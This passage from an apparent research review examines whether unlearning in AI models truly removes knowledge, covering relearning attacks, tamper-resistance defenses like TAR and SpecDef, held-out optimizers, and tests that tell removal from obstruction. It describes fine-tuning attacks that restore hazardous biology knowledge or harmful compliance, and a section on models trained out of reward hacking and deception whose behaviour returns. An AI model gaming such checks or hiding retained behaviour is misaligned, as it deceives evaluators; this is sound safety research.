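However, 10,000 steps should not be a general standard. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues found that a filtered model of the same size reached 60% after about 150 steps. Their model trained on the test questions themselves and could memorize the answers, while O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on scientific papers and then asked it questions about the subject. A reference model's relearning speed applies only to the data, optimizer and questions used to measure it.

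The filtered models also show that a model can score far above chance on WMDP without the knowledge it is meant to test. They scored about 40% on the full set of biology questions. Many of these questions can be guessed from the answer options. Choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered almost a third of the questions correctly when shown only the options. After O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions, the filtered models still scored about 34%, compared with 43% for the unfiltered one. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones scored no better than chance.

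This casts doubt on the usual target for unlearning. If a model that never learned the material scores 34% to 40%, an unlearned model that scores 25% has probably learned to answer badly on this subject or lost ordinary test-taking skill. A comparison at equal starting accuracy should therefore include the reference model's accuracy where possible.

Reference models are expensive. A $476,000 computing contract covered all of this project's pretraining runs, which produced models that the researchers describe as uncompetitive with others of their size. Anyone testing unlearning on a large commercial model would need a substitute, such as Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays, where the model before it learned the birthdays can serve as the reference.

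### When relearning is slower than the reference

Removing knowledge can make relearning only about as slow as first learning, so relearning much more slowly than the reference is a warning sign that something is obstructing learning.

The existing experiments are mostly consistent with this argument. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the models in which removal was most plausible relearned at close to the reference's speed. The same was generally true of Tran and Woo's image classifiers, while SpecDef, which removes nothing, kept a model from relearning at all.

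Rosati, Carbo and colleagues' rescaling experiment is a more direct test, because they knew which model held the knowledge. After they rescaled the unfiltered model's weights, it took 50% longer to relearn than the reference, the original filtered model, so the warning would have been correct. But before the rescaling, the unfiltered model had relearned at close to the reference's speed, even though nobody had removed anything from it. Training on the test questions had left too little difference between relearning and first learning. Rescaling also made the filtered model learn faster, so the reference's speed isn't fixed either. It would be safer to use several reference models and treat slow relearning as a warning only when it takes much longer than they do.

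False beliefs could also make a model relearn more slowly than the reference. O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of invented biology to the last stage of training, expecting that a misinformed model would be harder to teach than one that lacked the knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, these models did learn slightly more slowly than models with filtering alone. They had no true facts to recover, and the optimizer may have been working normally but with more to correct, in which case the warning would have been false. The effect was small, and on the other tests the misinformation gave no advantage and sometimes raised the models' scores.

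Removing too much could also slow relearning. A model that has lost ordinary cell biology along with the hazardous material has to relearn the basics first, so it would be slower than a reference model that still has them. The extra delay would come from real removal, but of the wrong knowledge, and the model should perform poorly on harmless biology before the attack.

These exceptions make a modest excess hard to interpret. They seem much less likely to explain a delay ten times as long as the reference's, especially in a model that still answers harmless biology questions well.

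The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a model that relearns at the reference's speed may still hold the knowledge. Suppose a suppressed model would normally recover in 100 steps, while a reference model needs 1,000 to learn the material for the first time. An obstacle that makes all the suppressed model's learning ten times slower would make it take 1,000 steps too. A developer who knows the reference's speed could tune the obstacle to match it. Capping the reward at the reference's speed removes the incentive for extreme obstruction, but moderate obstruction would still increase the reward.

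### Behaviors such as reward hacking

Developers also want to remove behaviors, such as deception or reward hacking (scoring well on a task in ways its designers did not intend). The same test is harder to apply to behaviors because the reference model may learn them almost immediately. If a clean reference model learns a behavior from 40 examples and a model that merely suppresses it needs 30, the test has to detect a difference of ten examples, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide.

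O'Brien and colleagues found signs of this problem in two smaller models from another group, one of which had been pretrained without toxic and harmful text. When they fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. They suggest that filtering protects against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but does little against a tendency that requires no particular facts. These models had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

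A model can also learn reward hacking from few examples. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking, mixed with an equal number of harmless examples, raised its hacking score from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100. Leaving out 151 of the demonstrations barely changed the score. An earlier attempt that trained far fewer added weights produced hardly any hacking, so even a clean model's learning speed depends on the kind of fine-tuning.

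What counts as slow relearning also depends on which clean model the tester picks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes two models with different character training, both of which rarely hacked. After the same reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded hacking, one hacked on 52% of a set of programming problems and the other on 13%. If a developer had corrected a hacking model and it returned to 30% under this training, its hacking would look suppressed compared with the 13% model and cured compared with the 52% model.

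There may be more room when relearning uses reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts, so if the model never tries a hack, there is no hack to reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) offers some support for this. It filtered hacks out of a model's fine-tuning data, and hacking stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. In models that had learned to hack from unfiltered data, corrective measures during reinforcement learning brought the rate below 20%. But the model that reached 52% had also hacked rarely at first, so a low starting rate doesn't guarantee slow learning.

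A few experiments have measured how fast other behaviors return after correction. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) takes models that had unlearned deception and retrains them on increasing numbers of deceptive examples. A version of the reasoning model QwQ trained to withstand such attacks gave deceptive answers about 4% of the time after ten examples and about 85% after 25. The second model tested resisted relearning better at 25 examples. Whether relearning within 25 examples is fast or slow depends on how many it would take to make a model deceptive for the first time.

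*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids the need for a clean model by training a behavior into a model, training it out and then reintroducing it. The longer the first stage lasted, the faster the behavior came back in the third. This is good evidence that the second stage did not fully erase the effects of the first, because otherwise the length of the first stage would not have mattered. In models with emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehavior that develops after training on a narrow bad task, harmless fine-tuning apparently removed the misbehavior, but it returned within a few steps.

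Such speeds can partly reflect the data's style, however. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once. After the training data were made superficially similar, with their meaning kept, the models instead went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A relearning test for behavior should therefore use data that look alike on the surface at every stage.

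No published work appears to measure how fast reward hacking returns after corrective training, compared with how fast a clean model learns it from the same data. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could teach one copy of a model to hack, correct it until it hacked as rarely as an untouched copy, and then train both on the same hacking tasks. If the corrected copy learned faster, and faster still after a longer initial period of hacking, the correction would have only suppressed the behavior.

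## Do varied attacks and held-out optimizers stop the selection of obstruction?

Varied attacks and held-out optimizers make it harder for an obstructed model to pass a relearning test, but they don't reliably prevent it. They work well against obstacles that depend on one particular training setup, but badly against an obstacle that slows many optimizers for the same reason. It is also hard to keep an attack held out, meaning that it plays no part in training or choosing the model, because developers learn from every result they see.

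### What a tester can vary

A relearning attack involves at least eight choices: the optimizer, the learning rate, its schedule, the number of examples per step, full fine-tuning or LoRA, the data, the length of the run and the random seed. Three options for each would make 6,561 combinations, so testers can only try a sample.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR's biology model against 26 attacks, one of the broader samples. Six used an optimizer other than standard AdamW, four changed the number of examples per step, two used LoRA, and two used biology text not used in training. The six simulated attacks in TAR's training all used AdamW, full fine-tuning and one of two learning rates, and they lasted 64 steps, compared with 500 for the test attacks. Many of the test attacks therefore differed from those in training, and the model resisted most of them. It did worst against LoRA and some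 learning rates not used in training.

There is also some evidence that training against varied attacks helps against attacks not used in training. Adding simulated attacks that train on harmless data before hazardous data lowered average accuracy over all 26 test attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. The 29-point drop after the two similar test attacks, described earlier, accounts for only about two points of this roughly ten-point drop, so accuracy after the other 24 must have fallen by about eight points on average.

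However, most of the 26 attacks in the suite were similar, using the same biology dataset and differing from a standard attack in only one or two ways. The six attacks with other optimizers used the same two learning rates as the main AdamW attacks. Suitable rates can differ between optimizers by orders of magnitude, so gradient descent at a rate chosen for AdamW may hardly change a model. A simple control would be to run every attack on a model known to suppress the knowledge and count only the attacks that restore it.

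Some of the attacks were not held out either. The researchers added several because those attacks had broken intermediate versions of TAR, and then used a version of one of them in training. A software fault also made the random seeds overlap at first, so the test attacks shuffled their data only in orders that had occurred in training. After correcting this, the researchers ran one attack with five different orders. TAR resisted consistently for about 500 steps, but the results varied after that. The attacks in the suite also last 500 steps, so the average of 35.2% doesn't show how well TAR resists longer attacks.

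### Data that share only a sentence pattern

Data are harder to vary well than settings, because it isn't obvious which data will bring the forgotten material back. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that sentence structure can matter more than topic, which is usually assumed to matter most.

They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made a Llama 2 model unlearn ten of the authors. They then tried to restore the full names of authors in this group with two kinds of data. The first contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded much like the forgotten questions.

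After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on data about the same people restored none of the names, even though the data contained them. Training on data with the same sentence pattern restored names after a few steps, although that data contained none of the unlearned names. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the restored names must have come from the weights.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by which words the model had unlearned. The forgotten answers all used stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning had suppressed these phrases more than the names. Fine-tuning on the same pattern restored the phrases, and the names came back with them.

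Yoon and colleagues also reexamined an earlier benchmark that ranked relearning data by topic, in which data on closer topics restored more of the unlearned knowledge. Each run made one pass through its dataset, so larger datasets got more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest score at any step, most of the difference between topics disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler text worked about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter.

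A tester who varied only the topic could therefore have passed a model that still held the names. To fix this, the researchers paraphrased the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning, and after 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, the names no longer returned. The model may really have lost more of the information, because unlearning now suppressed names and phrases about equally. But this test used the same kind of relearning data that had inspired the fix, so the data were no longer held out.

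### Searching for the worst case

A tester can also search for the attack settings that work best against each model, instead of fixing them in advance. *TamperBench* does this for 21 open models and nine tampering attacks, with 40 trials for each pair of model and attack, or 7,560 in total. The models include five defended versions of Llama 3 8B.

The main measure is a harmfulness score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. A trial counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among these trials, the most successful attack on each of the 21 models produced a harmfulness score above 0.74.

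Without the limit on lost ability, a search can find settings that wreck the model. For Qwen3-8B, one such search cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. The limit also improves how a relearning test treats collapse, because a collapsed run counts for neither side instead of counting as successful resistance, and the search goes on to other settings.

The rule doesn't penalize damage the defense itself causes, because it compares each model with its own state before the attack. TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76, one of the few visible benefits of any defense. But the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and most of the rest came from wrong answers.

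*TamperBench* reports both averages and worst cases, which can lead to different conclusions. A defense called CRL reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious fine-tuning, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL, and the worst case was almost unchanged. CRL may therefore help prevent accidents, but it does little against someone trying to remove the safeguard. An average over malicious attacks can also indicate how long an attacker would have to search for one that works.

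The worst case is more useful for checking whether unlearning removed something. If even one attack restores facts that its training data did not contain, the weights must have held them, however many other attacks failed. But the best result from 360 trials on a model will be partly due to luck, so a tester should repeat the winning attack with new seeds. A thorough search will also find the fastest way to teach the material to a model that never knew it, so the tester should run the same search on a reference model.

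This second weakness limits what the *TamperBench* results can show about removal. They concern a model's willingness to answer harmful requests rather than unlearned knowledge, and even a clean model may learn that willingness quickly.

*TamperBench* also comes close to testing selection directly. The researchers searched for the settings of two defenses, Booster and a version of TAR, that best resisted a single weakened attack. They then searched for new attack settings that would defeat the chosen models. Against the weakened attack, tuning the defense lowered Booster's harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, all the defended models scored at least 0.82, tuned or not. The benefit carried over to new settings of the weakened attack but not to the full-strength one, as we would expect if tuning had selected narrow resistance. However, the full-strength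 attack may have been too strong for either defense to make a difference.

### Optimizers that account for curvature

If an obstacle works by making the loss steep in some directions, an optimizer that adjusts for curvature seems a natural held-out test. Rosati and colleagues tried Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon. The first two estimate the curvature for each weight separately and take smaller steps where it is high. Muon discards the singular values of each update matrix, so it moves equally far in every direction the update contains.

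They first used these optimizers on Llama models protected by six earlier methods. The table gives results for four of these models and the unprotected model. Each figure is the highest average accuracy on the biology questions reached at any of three learning rates. Runs normally ended soon after accuracy passed 60%, so small differences above that level mean little.

| Model | Sophia | AdaHessian | Muon |
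|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 65% | 63% | 62% |
| RepNoise | 67% | 63% | 60% |
| RMU | 65% | 63% | 58% |
| Gradient difference | 63% | 60% | 44% |
| TAR | 62% | 28% | 30% |

Sophia restored the knowledge in all six protected models. AdaHessian restored it in all but TAR, which collapsed in every AdaHessian run, so a tester who had held out only AdaHessian would have concluded that TAR was robust even though Sophia could break it. Muon was much less effective, but it was also slow on the unprotected model, taking about 190 steps to pass 60% at its best learning rate, compared with about 16 to 26 for Sophia. Surviving Muon at these settings is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than surviving Sophia.

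Testing with an unfamiliar optimizer does not replace tuning a familiar one. In this case, AdamW had already restored all six models at a higher learning rate, so a search over learning rates would have found everything the new optimizers exposed.

The three optimizers did much worse against SpecDef, which enlarges some singular values and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. Every Sophia run collapsed at a multiplier of 1,000, every AdaHessian run at 10,000 and every Muon run at 100,000. Results were mixed at lower multipliers. For example, with a multiplier of 1,000 and the highest learning rate, Muon passed 60% after 140 steps on average, compared with 316 without SpecDef, though individual runs varied widely.

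SpecDef involves no training, so it had not been fitted to AdamW or any other optimizer. All three new optimizers were therefore fully held out, and a strongly deformed model that had lost no knowledge still resisted them.

The two-weight example from earlier helps explain why estimating curvature doesn't always help. In that example, the steep direction belonged to one weight and the shallow direction to the other. Suppose we turn the valley by 45 degrees, so that the loss is steep when $x$ and $y$ change together and shallow when they change in opposite directions. With curvatures of 1,000 and 1, the loss becomes

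$$L(x, y) = 250(x + y)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(x - y)^2$$

The condition number is still 1,000, but each weight taken alone now has a curvature of 500.5. An optimizer that corrects for curvature one weight at a time divides both slopes by the same number. This has the same effect as changing the learning rate, so the long, narrow valley is as hard to follow as before. Only an optimizer that accounts for how the two weights interact can correct for it.

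Rosati and colleagues found a similar pattern in the three-layer spiral network described earlier, which was small enough to calculate all the curvatures. After SpecDef, the sharpest curvature came mainly from interactions between weights. Methods that treat each weight or layer separately ignore these interactions. They tuned six optimizers on this network, before and after SpecDef. SpecDef lowered accuracy from 84% to 62% with KFAC, which estimates curvature layer by layer, and from 80% to 65% with AdaHessian. Newton's method uses all the curvatures, but it reached only about 62% even without SpecDef, so it was a weak test of whether using them all overcomes SpecDef.

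Sophia and AdaHessian fail for the same reason, so using both adds less than using two methods that fail for different reasons. Muon works differently, but it also needs a smaller learning rate as the maximum curvature rises. The attack that does undo SpecDef requires a larger model. It changes how the layers are written, so a suite made up only of optimizers would not include it.

A held-out attack can also succeed against a model that has nothing to recover. Rosati and colleagues tested one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. At one learning rate, the model failed to reach 60% on the biology questions within 510 steps, but it passed 60% after around 200 steps when they used more examples for each update. They suggest that the model's gradients may have been misleading for this task. But the attack trained on questions from the benchmark, so the more effective procedure may have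 taught the model the material for the first time.

### What happens when attacks share a weakness

A calculation shows how much protection several attacks can give, and how quickly they lose it when they share a weakness. Suppose an obstructed model has a 0.3 chance of surviving each of five attacks. If the attacks are independent, it survives all five with probability

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$$

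That looks like a strict test. But if developers try 200 such models, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3^5)^{200} \approx 0.39$$

Now suppose the attacks are correlated. A simple way to represent this is to assume that with probability $\rho$, a single obstacle decides the outcome of all five attacks together, so that the model either survives them all or fails them all. Otherwise the outcomes are independent. In this setup $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two attacks, and the chance of passing all five is

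$$0.3\rho + (1 - \rho)\,0.3^5$$

| Correlation between attacks | Chance that one obstructed model passes | Chance that at least one of 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 0.54% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 1.7% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 99.9% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in practice, makes a false pass almost certain. Adding more attacks of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because an obstructed model's chance of passing never falls below $0.3\rho$. With a correlation of 0.1, the model is about twelve times as likely to pass 26 attacks as to pass five independent ones.

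The correlation also affects how likely a passing model is to have really lost the knowledge. Suppose two more candidates have lost it and pass every attack. With independent attacks, about 0.5 of the 200 obstructed models would also pass on average, so about 80% of the passing models would have lost the knowledge. With a correlation of 0.1, about 6.4 obstructed models would pass, and that share would fall to about 24%.

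This all-or-nothing version is a reasonable picture of obstruction, where one feature of the weights can defeat many attacks at once, though real attacks could be correlated in less extreme ways. With a large enough multiplier, SpecDef brings the correlation between attacks close to one for the optimizers that Rosati and colleagues tried.

### How reuse wears out a held-out attack

The calculation above assumes that developers build 200 models without learning anything from the tests. If they learned only whether a model had passed all five independent attacks, they would need about 412 attempts on average to get one that did. If they see the result of each attack, and can work on one attack at a time while keeping resistance to the earlier ones, they need about $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ attempts per attack, or about 17 in total. TAR's developers did something similar when they trained against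 an attack that had broken earlier versions.

Statisticians have studied this problem for ordinary test data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) consider an analyst who keeps checking ideas against the same held-out dataset, or holdout. Once earlier results influence later ideas, the holdout is no longer independent of those ideas, and the analyst can start fitting its accidental features.

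Their method, Thresholdout, reveals as little as possible about the holdout. The analyst submits a quantity measured on the training data, such as a model's accuracy. If the value on the holdout is about the same, the analyst learns only that the two match. Otherwise, the analyst receives the holdout value with random noise added. This lets the analyst check a very large number of results against the holdout, as long as the two values don't differ too often.

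Brief answers help for a related reason. If the answers so far total $b$ bits, the analyst can have taken at most $2^b$ different paths. If each path has at most a $\beta$ chance of giving a misleading result, the chance of being misled on the path actually taken is at most $2^b\beta$. Reporting a single pass or fail keeps $b$ small, while publishing an accuracy curve for every attack makes it large.

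In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) apply the same idea to public leaderboards in machine-learning competitions. With an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Their method publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the team's previous best, so the error grows far more slowly. They also tested it on submissions to a real competition, where the ordinary leaderboard had shown little overfitting. Reusing a test set is therefore not always harmful, at least when the set is large and competitors aren't deliberately exploiting it.

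Relearning tests have a much smaller holdout, because what developers reuse is a handful of attacks rather than thousands of test examples. Blum and Hardt prove that with $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the worst-case error of any leaderboard is at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}$$

For 200 submissions and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring constant factors. If we treat each attack as one test example, 200 submissions and 26 attacks give about 0.45. The comparison is loose because attacks aren't random draws from a known population, but that makes the problem worse. Adding noise or hiding scores can't compensate for a suite with too few different attacks, or for attacks that all miss the same obstacle.

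Keeping a relearning test informative therefore depends mostly on a supply of new attacks. Someone other than the developer could hold several different kinds of attack in reserve, use them on a finished model and report only whether it passed. If the developer then changes the method because of the result, those attacks have become part of development, and the next version should be tested with new ones. The number of versions tried should also be public, because a pass on the first attempt is much stronger evidence than a pass on the two-hundredth.

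### Attacks designed for a particular defense

Research on image classifiers offers a precedent. In 2018 many defenses aimed to stop tiny changes to an image from making a classifier mislabel it, and standard attacks used the classifier's gradients to find such changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defenses at a leading conference relied on making those gradients unhelpful. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), such gradients are mainly missing or wrong, random, or far too small or too large, like the huge early gradients in TAR. The harmful changes still existed, and attacks designed around each defense could find them. These adaptive attacks are more likely than a fixed suite to find a weakness that standard attacks all miss. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) gives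 one warning sign, which is that attacks without access to the model's internals succeed where attacks with full access fail. But lists of warning signs can become targets too. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that researchers had begun to treat five common signs of unhelpful gradients as a sufficient test, even though some defenses that rely on such gradients don't show them.

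## Which further tests can tell removal from obstruction?

The most useful further tests check for retained knowledge without relying on fine-tuning, because an obstacle to training can't cause them to miss that knowledge. Measuring how fast a model learns harmless material also helps, because it exposes obstacles that slow all learning. None of these tests proves removal on its own, and each becomes less informative once developers train models to pass it.

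### Five models and five tests

Suppose a tester has a removed model, a suppressed model, a collapsed model and two obstructed models, none of which can answer questions about the forget set. Both obstructed models still hold the knowledge. One learns slowly only when the subject is the forgotten one, while the other learns everything slowly, as a model does after SpecDef.

The table gives the result we expect from each test, based on how each kind of model works. "Reference level" means the reference model's result.

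| Test | Removed | Suppressed | Obstructed for one task | Obstructed for all tasks | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning harmless new tasks | Normal | Normal | Normal, except perhaps on related subjects | Slow or unstable | Slow |
| Training on retain or unrelated data | Reference level | Knowledge often returns | Knowledge may return | Little change, or the model breaks | General abilities may return first |
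| Distance from the original weights | Usually large | Usually small | Small or large | Small or large | Usually large |
| Recovery without gradient training | Reference level | Knowledge returns | Knowledge returns | Knowledge returns | Nothing returns |
| Compression | Reference level | Knowledge often returns | Knowledge may return | Knowledge may return, or the model breaks | Nothing returns |

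The last column is uninformative throughout, so a tester should identify collapse with ordinary benchmarks and set those runs aside.

### Learning harmless new tasks

This test can expose the suppressed model described earlier, which took as long to relearn as the reference, 1,000 steps, because its learning had been slowed tenfold. A tester could teach both models some invented facts. If the reference learns them in 200 steps and the suppressed model needs 2,000, the slowdown is general. Dividing the suppressed model's 1,000 relearning steps by ten gives 100, compared with 1,000 for the reference, so it had a large head start on the forgotten material.

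A narrow obstacle is harder to detect. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biology model on economics, which is too far from biology to reveal an obstacle that affects only biology. Invented facts about harmless bacteria, in the same question format as the forget set, would be a better test. An obstacle to learning hazardous biology will probably also slow learning of these facts, since it is hard to obstruct one task without affecting others with similar data. But if the obstacle affects only hazardous biology, the model will pass the test despite it.

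### Training on the retain set

Like the held-out-facts test, this one uses training data that can't directly teach the forgotten material. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) applied it to image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison.

In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 network learned to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes, because a classifier would recognize ordinary ones even if it had not been trained on them.

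A model retrained without the forget set classified slightly under half of these pictures correctly, and several unlearning methods came close to that level. The researchers then trained all the models further on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forget set rose from around 50% to nearly 100% for several of the unlearning methods, but hardly changed for the retrained model. The retain set still contained thousands of other airplanes, but better recognition of airplanes in general can't explain the rise, because the retrained model had the same extra training without a similar rise.

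The effect was somewhat weaker with new pictures than with the retain set for the one unlearning method tested. Material the model has already seen may therefore provide a stronger test.

This test can also detect an obstacle that affects only one task, because an obstacle fitted to biology text may not interfere with training on other text. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a TAR model on TAR's own retain set restored much of the model's accuracy on biology questions. When Siddiqui and colleagues adapted TAR to image classifiers, it added no resistance beyond that of the underlying unlearning method.

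An obstacle that slows all training will keep the knowledge hidden because the weights barely change in any useful way. A tester can check for this by mixing new, harmless material into the retraining data. If the model doesn't learn that material, its failure to recover the forgotten knowledge isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed.

### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues then looked for features of the weights that predicted resistance, and found two. One was the distance $\|\theta_u - \theta_0\|$ between the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ and the original weights $\theta_0$. The other was whether the two models were separated by a barrier. To look for one, the researchers blended the weights,

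$$\theta(a) = (1 - a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\theta_u$$

and measured accuracy as $a$ went from 0 to 1. If accuracy drops sharply partway, there is a barrier. The retrained model had one. The methods that relearned most easily had moved the weights only slightly, and at least one of them had no barrier at all.

Both features were then used as training objectives. One method adds random noise to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. CBFT, an existing technique, raises the loss at the halfway point to create a barrier.

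Noise and rewarded distance resisted relearning best in the main experiments, although the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images. CBFT created a larger barrier than the other methods but resisted relearning less well than those two. So on CIFAR-10, a large barrier was no longer a good sign of resistance once training aimed to create one. CBFT did much better on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

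Distance was the more reliable predictor, but it also failed in one case. When the researchers used a network almost twice as large without retuning the settings, the method that rewards distance became vulnerable. They suspect the settings were wrong for the larger network.

Moving the weights a long distance also doesn't necessarily remove knowledge. In SpecDef's single-number example, the weights move a distance of almost 30,000, yet the output stays the same. An optimizer rewarded for distance might erase knowledge, or it might make changes unrelated to the forget set.

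A small distance from the original weights is still a useful warning that removal may have failed, since tiny changes are unlikely to erase much. A large distance was moderately good evidence of removal in models that weren't trained to increase it. In models that were, it is almost no evidence, so other tests are needed to show removal.

### Recovery without gradient training

An obstacle to training affects how the weights change, so it has little effect on a test that changes few or none of them. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) used such a test on image classifiers that had unlearned a whole class. Fine-tuning on a few examples had mostly failed to restore the class, and where it succeeded, it damaged the rest of the model. But the classifiers' internal representations of the forgotten images still formed a tight cluster. Using five images to locate the cluster,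 the researchers could often restore the class without gradient training.

| Model (CIFAR-10, one class forgotten) | Accuracy on the class after unlearning | After recovery without training |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 58.7% |
| SalUn | 0% | 95.3% |
| DELETE | 0% | 83.8% |
| Spotter, weak setting | 0% | 62.1% |
| Spotter, strong setting | 0% | 0.2% |

The retrained model reached 58.7% although it had never seen the class, because features it learned from the other nine classes were enough to identify many images of the missing class. A model from which the class has been removed should therefore score about 59% on this test, and a score near zero needs an explanation other than removal.

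Spotter, the researchers' own defense, includes a training term that scatters the representations of the forgotten class, which breaks up the cluster the test looks for. With that term switched off, recovery was 99.7%. Changing this one setting moved recovery from far above the retrained model's to far below it, passing close to it on the way.

The close match at the weak setting was probably a coincidence. When the models had to forget ten classes of CIFAR-100, the same setting left 88.3% recoverable, compared with 44.6% for the retrained model. The very low scores are weak evidence that Spotter has removed what the model learned from the forget set. Ha and colleagues would not count these scores as a fault, because they want the class to be unrecognizable, which is more than retraining achieves.

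Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, went further and used none of the original data. Their test uses a little gradient training, only on the classifier's last layer and with artificial data generated with the help of the unlearned model. If the classifier then recognizes real images of the forgotten class, it can't have learned what they look like from the artificial data.

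On CIFAR-10, average accuracy on the forgotten class rose from 0% to 95% for DELETE and from 0% to 33% for the retrained model. The researchers therefore subtract the retrained model's score and treat only the excess as strong evidence of leftover knowledge. They caution that a failure to relearn does not establish complete erasure. In one of their own results, their test recovered nothing after DELETE had unlearned five CIFAR-100 classes together, while the test from Ha and colleagues recovered 39%.

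These tests can also give false alarms. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, took internal features of a forgotten class from the original model, amplified them and inserted them into the unlearned one. This restored the class for most of the 12 methods they tested, but it also restored up to 99.6% of the images for a model retrained without the class. They point out that this model started from a checkpoint pretrained on a larger image collection and so inherited general features from it. The inserted features may also have supplied the missing information themselves, since they came from a model trained on the class.

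*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in language models. Some evaluations add so much new information that they reteach the model during the test. The paper recommends tests that add as little information as possible.

Reading a model's internal representations adds nothing to the model, but as *Association Restoration Test* (2026) points out, it does not show whether the model can use what the tester finds. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proposes comparing the representations with those of a retrained model and checking whether any remaining difference looks random or structured.

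Recovery without training is also possible in language models. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that models with safeguards against harmful fine-tuning could still produce harmful answers without any training.

### Compression

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. Neither adds information about the forget set, so if the knowledge returns after compression, the model still contained it beforehand.

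Suppose unlearning changed a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.5, which undoes the unlearning. If unlearning had changed the weight to 0.61, rounding would give 0.6, and the change would survive whether it had removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. The rounding test therefore catches suppression that relies on small changes, but an obstructed model can pass if the changes are larger. Rounding might also break a SpecDef model, because it mixes very large and very small values.

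Compression seems to be a weaker test than relearning. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) applied both to unlearned versions of a small Llama model and scored the answers with ROUGE, which measures overlap with the correct text. Compressing the models to 4 bits produced no clear pattern of recovery, but many of them relearned faster than the reference model.

### Evaluating the metrics themselves

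Dorna and colleagues ran these tests as part of a larger study of which unlearning metrics are reliable. They trained 30 models on a set of invented facts and 30 on similar data without those facts. A good metric should detect more knowledge in the first group. They measured this with faithfulness, the chance that a random model from the first group scores higher than a random one from the second. Faithfulness was 0.79 for ROUGE and 0.95 for the best of the 12 metrics, which compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers.

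They also measured how much a metric's score rises when a model relearns the facts. If the score rises by $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ for the unlearned one, the result is

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ref}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose the reference rises by 0.3. A suppressed model that rises by 0.6 scores 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. An obstructed model that rises by only 0.05 has a ratio of 6, but the cap reduces this to a perfect 1, hiding the excess that could reveal obstruction. A two-sided score would take the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, which gives the obstructed model about 0.17.

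The same problem affects scores for forgetting. On a scale where higher means less remaining knowledge, the retrained model scored 0.31 and gradient difference scored 0.97. A developer who tried to maximize this score would move away from the retrained model's result.

None of the eight unlearning methods in this project was designed to slow relearning, so the results don't show which metrics work on obstructed models. Researchers could test this with little effort by applying SpecDef to the 30 models that learned the facts. The altered models would retain all the knowledge they had, so a reliable metric should still rank them above the 30 that never learned the facts. Metrics based on outputs would do this automatically, but a relearning test would probably fail.

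The best metric may also depend on the type of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the exercise with 13 metrics on a model that handles both images and text. BLEU, another measure of text overlap, came first, and a version of ROUGE came second. In the earlier project, ROUGE ranked eighth of 12.

### Ways to combine the tests
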